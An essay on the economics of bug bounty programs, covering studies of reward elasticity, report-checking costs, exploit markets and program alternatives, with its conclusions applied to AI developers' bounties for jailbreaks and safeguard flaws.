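Early research made bounties look very cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's program cost about $580,000 for 501 rewards, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. Each program cost about $190,000 a year. Outsiders in the programs found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to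 Network Computing, the researchers estimated that one developer on a browser security team cost $100,000 in salary plus 50% in overhead, and judged that bounties were 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than hiring.

That comparison includes only the cost of the rewards, *R* in the formula. If one report in ten was valid and each report cost $300 to check, checking would add $3,000 to the cost of each finding, more than tripling Chrome's figure. Bounties could still have been cheaper than hiring, but the savings would have been smaller.

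Walshe and Simpson's figures also leave out the staff cost of checking reports. They collected data on 212 HackerOne programs in late 2018 and early 2019 and found that the average program paid about $84,000 a year for 156 valid reports, or $538 each. Under the same assumptions about checking, staff time would have cost another $468,000 a year, over five times as much as the rewards.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws found. Each researcher could find only a limited number of flaws in one program before running out of ideas. Discoveries also declined after launch, at a rate that implies about 40% as many in the tenth week as in the first. Maillart and colleagues concluded that a program should focus on recruiting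 new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also suggested raising rewards temporarily when a major update gives people something new to test, and lowering them when staff are overloaded.

Higher pay seems to bring in only a few more reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's private records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations of programs and more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program, meaning that 10% more pay brings 1% to 2% more valid reports. The median program received four valid reports a month, and doubling its rewards would have added about half a report a month.

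Low elasticity makes extra reports expensive because the company also pays the higher rate for reports it would have received anyway. In the invented bounty, a 10% raise would increase the reward from $2,000 to $2,200. With an elasticity of 0.2, valid reports would rise from 60 to 61.2, and spending on rewards would rise from $120,000 to $134,640. Each extra report would cost about $12,200 in rewards alone.

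Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low, because they couldn't account for how serious each flaw was. Ng worked at HackerOne, but a finding that higher pay achieves little is unlikely to help the company sell larger bounties. For a company choosing between paid and unpaid reporting, the study's main limit is that every program in the sample paid something, so it can estimate the effect of raising a reward from $500 to $600 but not the effect of removing it.

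### Google's 2024 pay rise

The best recent evidence suggests that money matters much more for the most valuable flaws than for others. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies a change Google made to its main program in July 2024, when it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the lowest tier unchanged. The paper compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, covering 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers.

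Google's average payment per flaw rose from $1,507 to $4,175, and flaws per month rose from 35 to 48. That gives an elasticity of 0.21, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure. Monthly spending on these rewards rose by about $148,000 for 13 more flaws, or roughly $11,500 per extra flaw.

Google also received better reports. The number its reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, with an elasticity of 1.34. For flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.24. The report counts are small, and the plausible range for the second elasticity is 2.2 to 32, so the response was strong but its size is uncertain. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers shifted toward the most sensitive systems.

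Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they warn that something else could have changed at the same time. The average payment also rose by 76% in two Google programs whose published rewards stayed the same, so average payments depend partly on which flaws people report. When the researchers excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer increased, but the number of high-value flaws still did. The increase in high-value flaws is therefore the more reliable result, and it matters most for setting rewards. A company that wants more serious findings should raise its top rewards and keep the others unchanged.

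### What may not carry over to AI

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI tools, and Sridhar and Ng's data end almost five years earlier. Someone with a good AI tool can now test many more products in an evening. A small reward may therefore attract more reports, both valid and invalid, than it used to.

Invalid reports also take longer to dismiss, because clear writing is no longer a good sign of careful work, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out. Even good AI-assisted work needs a lot of checking. Pesoli and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and submitted 112 reports, of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. At the rates Pesoli and colleagues assume, checking the reports would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted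 vulnerability.

Checking reports is probably even more expensive when the product is an AI model, because it takes repeated tries and specialist judgment. If checking one report cost $1,500 and one report in ten were valid, checking alone would cost $15,000 per valid report.

A valid jailbreak report may also provide less protection than a report of a software flaw, since blocking one jailbreak leaves others open. But a single universal jailbreak for biological weapons could enable far more harm than most software flaws. None of these economic studies measured how jailbreak reports respond to pay, so a developer would be guessing if it applied their elasticities to its own program.

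### Findings that go elsewhere

The formula leaves out what happens to a finding that nobody reports. A bounty might stop someone from selling it, which could be worth more than all the ordinary reports. Suppose the hypothetical bounty prevented one sale a year that would have led to $200,000 in damage. Its net extra cost would fall from $310,000 to $110,000, or $2,750 for each of the 40 extra findings.

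Prices for the best software exploits are far above any bounty. Pesoli and colleagues cite reports that the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024 and up to $3 million for Chrome. Buyers at those prices want exclusive, reliable tools that work against real targets, and building one takes much more effort than finding a flaw. Katie Moussouris, quoted by Computer Weekly, argues that "the offence will always be able to outbid the defence market" and that companies shouldn't try to compete on price.

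Jailbreaks of hosted models are less attractive to such buyers because the developer can watch for a technique and block it without warning. A criminal who needs one for a week might still pay a modest sum. A bounty of a few thousand dollars could compete with that, especially since the finder avoids the risk of dealing with criminals.

Evidence that people choose between reporting vulnerabilities and selling them is weak. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has suggested that researchers report fewer flaws when criminals can easily profit from them. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than comparable companies in other industries. This fits his suggestion, but financial companies may simply have better security.

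*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in Management Science, presents a mathematical model of hackers who can either report a flaw or exploit it. A bounty persuades some would-be attackers to report, but those who still prefer to attack may try harder because they face more competition. The bounty helps most when the company is poor at finding its own flaws or when many hackers are undecided between reporting and attacking. For jailbreaks, nobody knows how many are undecided.

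A reward can also encourage people to report a jailbreak privately instead of posting it, but this depends on the program's terms. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* describes how the incentive can fail when a company pays only the first finder and makes that person sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who finds the same flaw later has no reward to lose by publishing it and isn't bound by the agreement, so they have more reason to publish.

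### Rewards that displace other work

Paying for reports could discourage people who would have helped for free, for example because they come to see reporting as badly paid work. The economic studies can't test this because none followed a company as it introduced its first rewards. The low elasticities suggest that many people report for reasons other than money, but they don't show that payment drives those people away.

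Researchers move toward the work that pays best. After Google raised its rewards, the share of reports about its second-lowest tier of systems fell by about half. Google probably welcomed this, because its most sensitive systems matter more. A similar shift could do harm at an AI developer if large rewards for biological jailbreaks drew skilled testers away from work on agent hijacking.

Bounties may also affect a company's own staff. Moussouris told Computer Weekly that hiring managers feared losing people to a program that paid $250,000 and let former employees claim rewards after six months. An engineer at a large AI developer would be unlikely to resign for a $50,000 jailbreak reward, but could quietly tell a friend outside the company about a flaw so that the friend could claim it. A rule against rewarding flaws that staff already know about would help if the company records what its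 staff find.

A more common danger may be that a manager who sees outsiders finding flaws decides to spend less on internal testing. This would look like a success in the formula, because the outsiders would find more flaws and the cost per valid report would fall. The company should therefore track what share of the reported flaws its own tests ought to have caught, and improve those tests if that share rises.

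### Fixing flaws before paying for more

Moussouris's main objection to many bounties is that companies pay for flaws they aren't prepared to fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, she calls this "bug bounty Botox" because it improves a company's appearance while the underlying problems remain. She told Computer Weekly that her firm often finds "a big pile of unfixed bugs". Her remedy, according to Dark Reading's *Why Bug-Bounty Programs Are Failing Everyone*, is for a company to first know what systems it runs, train its developers and have a working process for repairs. The arithmetic supports her argument, although she has an interest in it because her firm, Luta Security, sells advice on building such processes.

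Suppose the invented company can fix only 25 flaws a year. With the unpaid program, it fixes all 20 findings at $2,500 each. With the bounty, it fixes 25 of the 60 findings at $14,400 each, and the five additional fixes cost $62,000 apiece. The company can choose which 25 to fix, which is valuable if the bounty turns up some very serious flaws, but it also ends the year with 35 known flaws unrepaired. Spending the extra $310,000 on engineers instead would probably protect customers better.

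Moussouris has also argued that bounties are useful only to large companies, because smaller ones lack the resources to trace a flaw to a faulty process and correct the process. Sridhar and Ng tested this by comparing companies of different sizes. If large companies learned more from each report, they should have received fewer reports over time, but they received very slightly more. This is weak evidence against her, because larger companies also have more software to attack, and the data don't show whether anyone fixed the flaws.

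Pesoli and colleagues expect AI to worsen the shortage of repair staff. A company can apply Moussouris's advice by not paying for reports until it has met its repair deadlines for the ones it already gets free, perhaps for two quarters in a row. For an AI developer, interim protections such as a new filter should count toward meeting those deadlines, since retraining may take months.

### What customers can infer

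A bounty can also reassure customers. Some large buyers ask suppliers how they receive vulnerability reports, and offering up to $20,000 for a report sounds more serious than just listing an email address. If the bounty helps the company win a contract, that is a benefit the formula leaves out. But Moussouris worries that bounties have become "virtue signalling", and customers can't tell from a list of rewards whether the company fixes the flaws.

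The breach figures in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* are weak evidence that bounties prevent breaches. Firms with bounties had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while breaches at firms without them rose from 71 to 97. The drop from nine to eight could easily be chance, and firms with bounties differ from the rest in many other ways.

Customers would learn more from the share of valid reported vulnerabilities that the company fixed on time. An unpaid program can publish that figure as easily as a paid one.

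### Alternatives to an open bounty

A company that wants to pay for testing doesn't have to open a bounty to everyone.

| Program | What the company pays for | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testers | Time | Before release, or with dangerous material | The company pays even if they find nothing |
| Invited bounty | Valid findings from chosen people | When invalid reports are costly to check | It misses talented people nobody knows |
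| Timed challenge | Valid findings in a set period | When a product or safeguard is new | It shows little about later versions |

**Contracted testers** are the easiest to budget for, and their contract can cover access to unreleased models. They can look expensive per finding. In O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*, Moussouris recalls that the US Defense Department paid $75,000 for 138 vulnerabilities, about $540 each, in a 21-day public challenge called Hack the Pentagon. Its usual contractors cost over $1 million a year and typically reported two or three flaws a month, or at least $28,000 per flaw. The comparison favors the challenge because outsiders were testing these systems legally for the first time and many easy flaws remained. The contractors' fee may also have covered other work.

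An invited bounty reduces the number of invalid reports much more than the number of researchers. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but around ten times as many invalid reports. Suppose the invented company keeps its unpaid program open and adds an invited bounty. If valid reports fall in proportion to the number of researchers, the bounty would get 17 valid reports and 54 invalid ones instead of 60 and 540. With the same reward and fixed cost, the total would be $115,300, or about $6,800 per valid report. This is slightly less than the open bounty's $7,750 per extra finding, and a surge of invalid reports from uninvited people wouldn't raise it. However, the company would get fewer extra findings, and some of the 17 valid reports might duplicate ones it received free.

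The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has suggested a similar mixture for AI safeguards, in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, adds two intermediate options. A program can admit anyone whose identity a platform has checked, or publish a short description and let people apply to see the rest. Parsons works for Intigriti, which sells all of these options, but he concedes that nobody yet has good benchmarks for how much to pay safeguard testers.

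A company can also keep a bounty open but make reports harder to submit, for example by requiring a deposit or limiting newcomers to one report a day. In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) model how such rules discourage researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their model, a company with low checking costs loses more from missed flaws than it saves, while one with high checking costs can gain. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules.

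They also offer a test that a company can partly run on its own records. A rule has helped if it saves more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it has lost. For example, suppose a deposit saves $200,000 a year and valid severe reports fall by four. The deposit has helped if a breach costs less than $50,000. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers won't find every flaw that researchers miss. Waiting to see whether breaches increase isn't practical, since in the researchers' example a company could detect the drop in reports after about 13 events but would need about 112 to detect the change in breaches.

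### Choosing a program

A small application company that builds on another developer's model should start with an unpaid program and hire testers before major releases. The same few engineers probably check reports and write fixes, so a flood of reports would stop their other work. The company can't repair the underlying model, so it would have to forward reports about that model to its developer. If it later meets its repair deadlines and wants more findings, it could run a two-week challenge with a fixed prize budget to limit spending on rewards. Its size shouldn't deter researchers. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a company at the 75th percentile of revenue in their sample received only 0.05 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. The median bounty was $367.

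The developer of a leading model needs several programs because the reports it receives differ so much. An open bounty suits ordinary security flaws and hijacked agents, since staff can test those claims and one missed flaw could affect millions of users. Contracted testers and an invitation-only bounty make more sense for biological jailbreaks, because few people can judge the results and the material is dangerous. The developer should still keep an unpaid channel open to everyone for jailbreaks. Paying even $25,750 for an extra serious finding would be a small expense for such a company. Its scarcest resource is expert reviewers' time, so it should compare programs by serious findings per hour of review.

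A large developer could also test whether its rewards work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that AI companies study this, since their safety bounties may make a negligible difference. A developer could, for example, pay for jailbreaks of some products but not of others with similar safeguards, then compare the serious findings. Alternating paid and unpaid months on one product would be a worse design, because people would hold their reports until the next paid month.

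An open-source project run by volunteers should usually not pay for reports, even if a sponsor offers the money. A sponsor's $60,000 would cover 30 rewards of $2,000, and each reported flaw would give the volunteers more work. The same money would buy 600 hours of a maintainer's time at $100 an hour. Pesoli and colleagues argue that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for more of its security, including the work of checking and fixing flaws. A sponsor that still wants to reward outsiders could pay for patches that the maintainers have accepted, as Google does, so that the project gets fixes as well as reports.
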